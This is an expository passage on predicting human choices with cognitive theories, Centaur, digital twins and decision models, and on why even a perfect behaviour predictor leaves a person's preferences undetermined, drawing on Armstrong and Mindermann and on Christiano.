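The cognitive models, which include a version of prospect theory, are explicit theories of particular tasks. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its score of 0.44 means it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models.

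In the task with the new cover story, participants choose between two vehicles that usually take them to different places, and then look for rewards there. Psych-101 contained a version with spaceships and alien planets, while the new version had magic carpets and genies. A model that had only memorised the spaceship text would have done badly, so the result is evidence of some generalisation, though to a task with the same structure. The logic questions differed more from the tasks in Psych-101, and Binz and colleagues had no cognitive model to compare on them.

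Centaur's margins over the cognitive models probably overstate the difference. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit such models to each individual and test them on the same person's later choices. Here the cognitive models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to, while Centaur could learn about each person from the earlier choices in its input text.

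### Does Centaur use the task or only the sequence of choices?

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict them quite well without knowing what they are about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat cognitive models even when they removed the task and left only the choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, extended this test on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. When given only the choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the tasks. It beat those models on all four when they removed only the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. They conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions.

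The last of these tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text after the false instruction still showed a participant who pressed different keys. A good predictor of that participant should not have answered J every time. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text in every comparison. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but not refuted the broader programme.

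A larger retest supports Centaur's approach. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. In about thirty experiments, they replaced what participants saw and the results they got with generic placeholders, but left the choices intact. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. The models must therefore have been using the details of the task, although Oh and Gobet did not test the original Centaur this way.

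They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Larger models did clearly better on eighteen unfamiliar experiments, but only three of the fourteen models beat a general language model with no training on human choices. Training on Psych-101 helps a great deal with the kinds of experiment it covers, but much less reliably with other kinds.

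### Can it act like a participant by itself?

In the tests so far, the model predicts one choice at a time from a real person's earlier choices. In a simulation, it has to continue from its own earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. Players mostly stick with the better machine, so predicting that a player will repeat her last choice works well on almost every turn. But a simulated player who follows that rule keeps choosing the same machine after the swap.

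When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur by itself in this game, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. The original Llama predicted individual choices less well, but its switching was more like a person's. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as many points as people in the same game and explored to a similar degree. A simulation can therefore match people's average score without reproducing how they respond to a change in the game. It needs to reproduce those responses if we want to use it to forecast behaviour in a new situation.

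Centaur can also behave in ways that no human could. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article in *Science*, describes tests by Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues in which it recalled up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. Peters (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 18*, gives a lower figure, 64 digits, and adds that Centaur retained a list either completely or not at all. Peters also says that the testers tried telling it to have a perfect memory. A person given that strange instruction would still forget.

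### Prediction without explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that even a Centaur that passed such tests would not explain human behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues gave other language models a description of the spaceship task but no training on it, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. If quite different systems can match the same choices, a good match is little evidence that any of them works as people do.

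Binz largely accepts this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but can serve as a benchmark for theories. Oh and Gobet likewise recommend using such models to estimate the noise ceiling, but only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. Good predictions are enough for the caterer, but they are not enough to infer what the office worker wants.

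### Learning about one person without retraining

Centaur's weights are the same for everyone. It adapts to a person because her earlier choices are part of its input, and a small example shows why training produces this. Suppose half of the workers in the training data take fruit 90% of the time and the other half 20%. For someone new, the best prediction is 55%. If she then takes cake, the chance that she belongs to the fruit-loving half drops to

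0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11

The best prediction for her next choice is now 0.11 × 90% + 0.89 × 20%, or about 28%. A network that maximises the log-likelihood will learn to output about 28% after one cake, even though nobody specified that there are two groups. This is similar to the Bayesian calculation in the gridworld, except that the groups differ in what they do and not necessarily in what they want.

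A *digital twin* works the same way, but with a richer history. Researchers put someone's survey answers or an interview with her into a language model's prompt and ask the model to answer new questions as she would. In *Cross-Centaur* (2026), the prompt contains what a participant did in one experiment and a description of another, and the model predicts what she will do in the second.

Tabular foundation models work on tables instead of text. Their developers train them on a huge number of different tables, often artificial ones, to fill in missing entries. To predict what the office worker will choose today, we would enter a row for each past choice, with columns for the snacks on offer, the time of day and the snack she took. We would then add a row for today with the snack she took left blank. The model returns a probability for each snack in one pass, with no change to its weights.

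### Where the preference is

In an inverse-planning program, the preference is a variable that a researcher defines, such as *U* in the gridworld or the weights on the two players' payoffs in the Utility Bayesian Model. We can read the variable's probable values directly, but their accuracy depends on how accurate the program's choice rule is.

A behaviour predictor has no such variable. Its closest equivalent is the set of scores that the network computes just before its final step, which turns them into probabilities using the logit formula, where they take the place of utilities. But a network that predicted the office worker's snacks perfectly would score fruit 1.39 above cake when she orders ahead and 0.41 below it at the trolley. These differences are the log-odds we calculated from the snack table, and they still include the effects of temptation and any wish to impress a colleague.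 The network may also represent something like her preference in its internal calculations, if that helps it to predict, but the training objective does not require this or label the result.

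## Do generative models predict choices better than behavioural theories?

A neural network can learn almost any regular pattern in people's choices, whereas a behavioural theory can fit only the patterns its formula allows. So with enough data, we would expect the network to predict better. It usually does when the new choices resemble the ones it learned from, though often by a small margin. Networks do less well at predicting unfamiliar kinds of choice or what a particular person will do.

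### How to score a prediction

A flexible model can memorise the choices it learns from, so researchers test it on choices held out of its training. In tenfold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, train the model on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The score is either the average of −log P, as with Centaur, where P is the probability the model gave to the observed choice, or the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

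Neither number means much alone, because some choices are harder to predict than others. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model's error with two benchmarks. One is the error of a naive rule, such as guessing. The other is the noise ceiling, the lowest error achievable with the same information. A model's *completeness* is the share of the gap between them that it closes:

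completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

Suppose half of the office worker's snack records are advance orders and half are choices at the trolley. A logit model with one fixed utility for each snack gives fruit a 60% chance in both cases, so its average −log P is 0.673. The average is 0.693 if each snack gets a 50% chance, and 0.587 for the best possible predictions, which give fruit an 80% chance in advance orders and a 40% chance at the trolley. The logit model is therefore (0.693 − 0.673)/(0.693 − 0.587), or 19%, complete. The present-bias model and the model in which she orders fruit for show both fit the two percentages exactly, so both are 100% complete.

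In experiments, researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts the average answer that other people gave to the same question. This works only if many people answered each question. Fudenberg and colleagues had data from 179 students in Zurich, who gave cash values for the same 50 bets, each with two possible outcomes:

| Prediction rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
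|---|---|---|
| The bet's average payout | 103.8 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.7 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.4 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.6 | 100% |

No learned model given only the bet could do much better than prospect theory here. The remaining error arises because students valued the same bet differently, so a model also given information about each student might do better.

Other theories leave more room for improvement. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people play an unfamiliar game was between 67% and 97% complete, depending on the games. The best theory they tested for how people make up "random" coin tosses was only 24% complete.

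A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of restrictiveness. Researchers generate random patterns of answers and measure how badly the theory fits them, on a scale where 0 means it can fit any pattern. Liang reports that prospect theory scores only 0.28 for bets with two outcomes, so its 95% completeness is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Prospect theory rules out more patterns when bets have more outcomes.

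Completeness also measures a theory's fit only at its best-fitting parameter values, even if the theory allows many others that fit badly. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that averages the error over all the values that are plausible under the theory, so a theory that is vague about its parameters scores lower.

### Choices between gambles

Theories do worse when people choose between two gambles than when they put a value on one. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports what was then the largest experiment on such choices, with about 13,000 pairs of gambles. The study used neural networks that kept the structure of a theory but not its formulas. One network learned the utility of each prize and used the stated probabilities. Another also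 learned how people weight probabilities.

According to Liang, the version with learned weights predicted slightly better than the one without, and better than prospect theory with its usual formulas. But *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* explains that even these optimised theories missed much of the variation in people's choices. Peterson and colleagues predicted choices better with a model in which people mix several strategies. The mixture depends on features of the gambles, such as the largest and smallest prizes and how spread out the prizes are.

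These results suggested that with enough data, a network could find what theorists had missed. Later work showed that a good theory still helps. The theory in question is BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, which Ido Erev and colleagues developed to predict choices between gambles. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* sets out how it works. A simulated person adds up three things:

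- the difference between the two gambles' estimated average payouts
- the difference between the averages of a few outcomes that she imagines for each gamble
- random noise

She takes the first gamble if the total is positive and the second if it is negative.

Suppose, ignoring noise, that she can have $3 for certain or a 10% chance of $35, which is worth $3.50 on average. If she imagines one outcome of the gamble, nine times out of ten she imagines winning nothing. Getting $3 less in that imagined outcome outweighs the gamble's $0.50 advantage in average payout, so she takes the sure $3. If she imagines five outcomes, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them is a win, and she again takes the $3. She therefore usually turns down the option with the higher average payout, because a small sample tends to miss a rare prize. BEAST simulates 4,000 such people, who differ in how many outcomes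 they imagine, how noisy they are and how much they rely on each of four ways of imagining outcomes, some of which are biased.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict such choices. Entrants received people's choices in 210 problems and had to predict how often people would choose each gamble in 60 new problems. The table scores each entry as a number of people. A score of 15 means that we would have to observe about 15 people's choices before their average predicted the next person's choice as well as the model does.

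| Entry | Rank out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST combined with machine learning | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best entry without machine learning, based on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only entry without any behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The winner's lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant. The winning model used a description of the gambles, BEAST's prediction, and separate measures of the tendencies that BEAST combines. The gradient boosting algorithm turned these inputs into a prediction by building many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's, so the algorithm mostly made small adjustments to the theory. The choice of theory mattered more than these adjustments. On problems with known probabilities and no feedback, BEAST alone scored 15.2 and a version of prospect theory scored 7.2.

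With only 210 problems to learn from, a model without a theory was at a disadvantage. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same work, tested the winning model, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. It predicted choices more accurately than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) combines the two approaches in another way, using BEAST as a starting point for a neural network that then learns from people's choices.

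Learned models can also help repair a theory. Liang describes how she and Fudenberg looked at games in which an algorithm predicted people's moves correctly and the leading theory did not. In those games, people acted as if they disliked risk, which the theory ignored. Once she and Fudenberg added risk aversion, the theory predicted as well as the algorithm. A gap in accuracy may therefore show only that the theory is missing a term.

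### Unfamiliar gambles

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested how well models fitted to data from one setting predict behaviour in others. They collected the cash values that 44 groups of people had given to bets in earlier experiments. They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible algorithms that had no economic theory built in, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

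When they trained and tested the models on the same group, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though prospect theory's average error was only 6% higher than the random forest's. They then trained each model on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve on the second group. In the worst 5% of cases, this ratio was at least 2.6 for prospect theory and at least 6.4 for the random forest.

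The difference almost disappeared when Andrews and colleagues used only data from 30 groups in different countries who had valued nearly the same 27 bets. The black boxes predicted new people's valuations about as well as the theories did. The random forest had therefore done worse because the bets were new, not because it had learned quirks of one group that did not apply to the next.

A simplified example from the same study shows why. Suppose people in one group value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility fits this answer if the utility of *z* dollars is about *z*^0.58. A decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for everything. For a bet that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, expected utility predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, even though the bet pays at least $10. Expected utility specifies how the values of different bets are related,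 but the tree would have to learn this from examples.

More varied training data reduce the problem. The gap narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups instead of one, though they did not test neural networks trained on data comparable to that used for Centaur or BEAST-GB. Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB predicts choices well in experimental settings outside its training data, and does so better than using people's choices in one setting to predict those in another directly. A hybrid model can therefore combine the accuracy of machine learning with the theory's ability to extrapolate.

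Policy changes are a harder test than new bets. Andrews and colleagues' forecasts of error assume that the new setting comes from the same pool as the old ones, which is unlikely if a government introduces a tax that nobody has faced before. Some evidence suggests that theories help here too. Liang cites a study by Gechter and colleagues of conditional payments to poor families, in which models with an explicit economic structure gave better policy recommendations in new contexts than black-box models did.

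### Predicting one person

All of these tests concern groups, but digital twins are meant to predict what one particular person will do. Two early studies were encouraging. In one, researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each. Twins built from these interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

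They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and her twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale's length. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high if the people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same.

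| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full twin | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not make twins significantly more accurate than demographic facts did, but they did improve the correlation. This can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A full twin might predict 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still off by one point each time. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people.

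The interview study reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting the common answer to each question. If most people strongly support one proposal and oppose another, those predictions will match the pattern of nearly everyone's answers without using any information about them as individuals.

Peng and colleagues found five ways in which the twins misrepresented people:

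- Twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They rely on stereotypes. A full twin's answers were closer to those of the demographics-only model (an average gap of 0.13 of the scale) than to the person's own (0.25).
- They match some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
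- They have an ideological slant. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- They are too rational and know too much. Twins answered factual questions almost perfectly, and did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular.

The last of these is especially relevant to inferring preferences, because a model that leaves out people's mistakes can't help us correct for them. Twins did reproduce one well-known bias, the tendency to accept a default, in a classic experiment but not in a new design. They had probably learned the published result from their training data, so success on famous experiments is poor evidence that a model would predict a bias elsewhere.

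Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a general language model from OpenAI. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and twins based on Centaur did worse. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, which limits how accurate any twin could be. Peng and colleagues don't estimate that limit for their 164 outcomes, so we can't say how close the twins come to it.

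Twins were more useful for predicting averages. Their mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error we would expect from surveying ten people.

### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Other researchers have found that language models with no personal data also predict choices that are too rational. *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are* (Liu et al., 2025) compared language models' predictions with people's choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher average payout more often than they actually did.

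One possible cause is how developers train these models. They first train a model to predict text, which produces a *base* model. They then train it further to give answers that people rate highly, often using the kind of reward model described earlier, which produces an *aligned* model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with aligned models from the same developers. They measured how closely the probabilities each model assigned to a person's possible moves correlated with what people did.

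Their main test used 10,050 decisions from games with several rounds. In one game, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends a message to a buyer, who decides whether to buy. Over 20 rounds, the buyer learns whether to trust the seller. The table shows how often each type of model predicted better, leaving out pairs in which neither predicted well:

| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
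|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Persuading a buyer | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two simple games, repeated ten times | 81 | 13 |
| Simple games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between gambles | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's choices better than aligned models in the repeated games, winning 213 comparisons to 22, but aligned models predicted better when people chose only once. The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In bargaining, aligned models predicted the first round better in 61 of 93 pairs, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do did not change this pattern.

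Shapira and colleagues explain this by what people approve of. After several rounds, players retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and raters tend not to reward such behaviour in a model's answers. In theory, the standard training method changes the probability of each response *k* to

P(*k*) ∝ P_base(*k*) × exp(*r*ₖ/τ)

where *r*ₖ is the reward for that response and τ controls how far training can move the model. Suppose a base model gives a cheated player a 40% chance of retaliating and a 60% chance of forgiving, and that forgiving earns one more point of reward. If τ is 0.5, the odds of forgiving rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11. The aligned model now gives forgiveness a 92% chance, although players have not become any more forgiving.

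In games played once, there is nothing to retaliate for, and people's choices are closer to what game theory recommends. Aligned models' predictions were closer to those recommendations than base models' were, but not as close as people's choices. The correlation with game theory was 0.62 for people's choices, 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models. Aligned models may also have an advantage because textbooks often discuss these games.

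Aligned models predicted choices between gambles better than base models did, even though Liu and colleagues found that aligned models expect people to be too rational in such choices. Both results can hold, because a model that expects too much rationality can still predict better than one that makes larger errors of other kinds. Shapira and colleagues measured only which model in each pair was better, and did not include a behavioural theory. They could test only models whose developers had released the base version, so the result may not extend to the strongest commercial models. The people in their repeated games were also playing against language models, usually without knowing it.

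### Typical answers and the spread of answers

Language models also tend to give the most common human answer too often. *Decision Models*, a class of AI models that appeared in 2026, may do better. They take a description of a situation and a list of options, and return a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing text. Developers train them for tasks such as deciding which customer requests are urgent, not to imitate people.

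Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*. To measure how typical a model's answers were, they drew one answer from the model and one from a person. The model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. Suppose 60% of an office takes cake and 40% takes fruit. A model that always answers "cake" wins whenever the person drawn took fruit, which is 40% of the time. A person from the same office, drawn in the model's place, would win only 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). A model can therefore beat people on this test by always giving the most common answer, so Saxena and colleagues also measured how far the distribution of its answers was from people's.

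In a survey, 1,000 American households said how they would adjust their spending if their earnings rose or fell by 10%. The four strongest Decision Models matched the spread of answers better than every language model, and predicted typical answers about as well. Most language models put so much probability on a few answers that giving all seven options equal probability would have matched the spread better. In classic economic games, the strongest Decision Models matched the spread better than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, but every language model predicted typical answers better.

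The third test used a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and an alternative, such as working from home, at various wages. As the wage gap changed, people shifted gradually from one job to the other. The strongest Decision Models did the same, while language models switched abruptly.

This is an improvement on language models, but a logit model would also produce a gradual shift, and Saxena and colleagues did not compare Decision Models with any behavioural theory. The human results may also have been in the models' training data, since all three datasets were public. The models also reproduced little of people's carelessness. An estimated 25 to 30% of the applicants chose at random because they were not paying attention, compared with less than 10% for nearly all the models. Saxena and colleagues removed these random choices before comparing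 the curves.

### Averages, individuals and new settings

All of these methods can work for a caterer predicting how much fruit an office will take next week, but last week's total may predict it just as well. If the caterer has no records, asking ten workers would probably work about as well as simulating the whole office with digital twins.

Predicting what the office worker herself will choose requires information about her. Her past choices from the same trolley are a good guide to her next one. Judging by Peng and colleagues' results, her answers to hundreds of questions on other subjects would add little to a prediction based on her age, education and income.

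The caterer's hardest problem is still to forecast what she will order if he makes the order forms private. Behavioural theories have extrapolated better than generative models, but most of the evidence comes from new gambles. He would also have to choose between the present-bias model and the fruit-for-show model. Both have 100% completeness on her existing records, so completeness can't help him choose.

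## Why can a perfect predictor of behaviour leave preferences undetermined?

Suppose the caterer had a perfect predictor of the office worker's behaviour. It would give him her whole policy, including what she would do in situations she has never met, so he could look up what she would order on a private form. Suppose he finds that, even in private, she would still order fruit a week ahead and still take cake from the trolley. He would then have good reason to doubt that she orders fruit for show, but even with a perfect forecast of her choices, he still wouldn't know whether taking the cake is a mistake.

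Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the "easy goal inference problem". Given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. The problem is easy only in that it removes the limits on data and computing. In his post on the AI Alignment Forum, Christiano described it as wide open.

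A machine with a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour can copy her exactly. To do better on her behalf, it also needs a way to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and better prediction doesn't provide one. Christiano accepts that a simple assumption about errors can be good enough in a narrow domain such as driving, where people are roughly rational, but he doubts that one would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that describing how people fall short of their goals is no easier than describing everything they do.

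### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem formally. They call the choice rule a *planner*. A planner *p* is a function that takes any reward function *R* and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality and all of her biases. A planner–reward pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her policy π if

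*p*(*R*) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that we know a person's policy π perfectly and examines which pairs of planner *p* and reward *R* are compatible with it. Its first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Since this works for any *R*, knowing someone's policy does not rule out any reward function.

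Behaviour also rules out few planners. If a planner can produce the observed policy, some reward makes it do so, and the planner paired with that reward fits the behaviour. We could reject a planner that always picks the first snack on the list if the office worker ever picked the second, but we couldn't reject one merely because it seems strange.

This problem is worse than the one with the man who goes to the gym. Two rewards explained his attendance equally well, but we could tell them apart by watching him after the equipment broke, because we assumed that he maximised his reward apart from random shocks. Here the policy already specifies behaviour in every situation, including broken equipment, so more observation can't help, and we have assumed nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply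 what ought to be the case.

### Five explanations of the same snacks

The formal results are for policies without randomness, so we assume the office worker always makes her most frequent choice, which is fruit when she orders ahead and cake at the trolley. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that can reproduce any policy. The table shows them for the snacks, along with the present-bias model (with the earlier values of 0.7 for present bias, 8 for fruit and 6 for cake) and its opposite.

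| Planner | Reward | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: orders fruit ahead and takes cake at the trolley, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Fruit ahead, cake at the trolley |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Cake ahead, fruit at the trolley |
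| Present-biased | Fruit 8, cake 6 | Fruit both times |
| Present-biased, but picks the worst option instead of the best | Fruit −8, cake −6 | Cake both times |

All five pairs give the same policy. Under the indifferent pair, she wants nothing and is following a routine. Under the greedy pair, she always gets exactly what she wants, and under the anti-greedy pair she never does. In the last row, she dislikes fruit more than cake and consistently chooses whatever seems worse to her. At the trolley, present bias shrinks the fruit's −8 to −5.6, so the cake, at −6, now seems worse and she takes it.

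The last row is an implausible account of a real person, but it fits her behaviour as well as the present-bias model does. We reject it because of what we already believe about people.

### How badly could an assistant serve her?

Suppose the caterer has an automatic system that sends her one snack a week for ten weeks. Under one of its two candidate rewards, fruit is worth 1 and cake 0, and under the other the values are swapped. If the system sends fruit in *f* of the weeks, its total falls short of the best possible by 10 − *f* under the fruit reward and by *f* under the cake reward. These two shortfalls add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The largest possible shortfall is 10, so whatever the system sends, it risks a shortfall at least half that large. Alternating between fruit and cake keeps the shortfall to exactly 5 under either reward.

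This shortfall is called regret. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved the general version by pairing each reward with its opposite in this way. For a reward *R* that is always between 0 and 1, let *M* be the highest total that any policy could earn over *t* steps, *m* the lowest, and *G* the total the system actually earns. The system's regret is *M* − *G*. Under the opposite reward, 1 − *R*, the system earns *t* − *G* and the best possible total is *t* − *m*, so its regret is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, the largest regret possible under *R*, so at least one of them is at least half of *M* − *m*. Choosing the *R* with the largest *M* − *m* gives the bound.

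Everitt and colleagues studied robots whose reward signal may be faulty, such as one that registers a high reward for standing in the shower. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result by treating a person's behaviour as a faulty signal of her reward. Part of the remedy also applies to human preferences. Everitt and colleagues get positive results only by assuming that the signal is correct in certain situations, or at least faulty in only a limited number of them. Treating the office worker's advance orders as free of bias is an assumption of the same kind.

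The bound describes the worst case, so it allows for the opposite reward however unlikely that reward is. A caterer who thinks it very unlikely that she hates fruit can expect to serve her much better than in the worst case, but he can't infer that opinion from her policy.

### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The same preference might rule out the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra binary digit in its program. All compatible pairs predict her policy equally well, so under Bayes' rule, observing it does not change the odds between them. A pair that needs 20 more digits than another remains about a million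 times less probable.

The degenerate pairs do very well by this standard. Write *K* for the length of the shortest program and *c* for a small constant. Any compatible pair gives us the policy if we apply its planner to its reward, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself:

*K*(any compatible pair) ≥ *K*(π) − *c*

In the other direction, a few lines of code turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the proposed action matches what she would do. The planner then tries each action and keeps the one with the highest reward. Therefore

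*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*

Together, these inequalities put the degenerate pairs within a small constant of the simplest explanation there could be.

Reversing a sensible pair also adds almost no complexity. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then applies *p*. Given the reward −*R*, −*p* restores the original sign and returns *p*(*R*), the observed policy. The two minus signs add a few symbols at most, and sometimes none, because a program that picks the smallest of several losses is as short as one that picks the largest of several gains. A simplicity prior therefore can't determine whether the office worker wants fruit or wants to avoid it.

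Opposite rewards also arise in more ordinary cases. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has an excellent hand, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think she will probably win because her cards are good, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he will because he has bet so confidently. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both lead her to call. We could normally find out more by watching her when she knows what Bob holds, though we would again have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Reading the procedure in her head would also help, but only if we knew which part of it represented her chance of winning.

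Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we look only for a simple reward, we get the indifferent pair, because its reward is zero everywhere. If we look only for a simple planner, few are simpler than the greedy one. Penalising running time doesn't rule out the indifferent pair either, since its planner only runs the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it could still allow mixtures of them, such as one that uses the indifferent pair for advance orders and the greedy pair at the trolley.

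### The part that nobody has proved

The proofs so far assume a suitable programming language. They show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, and that any sensible pair has an opposite of about the same complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three arguments for this.

A sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about human error, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This doesn't by itself show that the pair is more complex than the policy. The effect of irrelevant numbers is part of people's behaviour, so a program for the policy has to contain that detail too. The pair would be more complex only if it needed information that the policy lacks.

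A better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people violate expected utility theory. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued that one answer was rational, some participants changed their minds. If two judges can know everything about the office worker's behaviour and still disagree about which choices were errors, picking one judge's verdict adds information that the worker's policy doesn't contain.

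Armstrong and Mindermann also point to the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. That history is weak evidence, because nobody has had a complete human policy to work from.

The conjecture could be false. If the office worker's brain stores something like a reward and plans with it, the shortest program for her behaviour might do the same. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they would have to contain the sensible one to compute the policy. But the opposite pair would still be about as simple, so we might be able to use simplicity to narrow the possible rewards to *R* and −*R*, but not to choose between them.

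The same trick is possible in physics. We could describe the history of the universe as an empty beginning plus a "law" that lists everything that happens, and this description need not be much longer than the best alternative. Physicists manage anyway because they can test a proposed law with a new experiment. The caterer can't use new experiments to choose between the five pairs, because his predictor already contains the result of every experiment he could run on the office worker, and the pairs agree on all of them.

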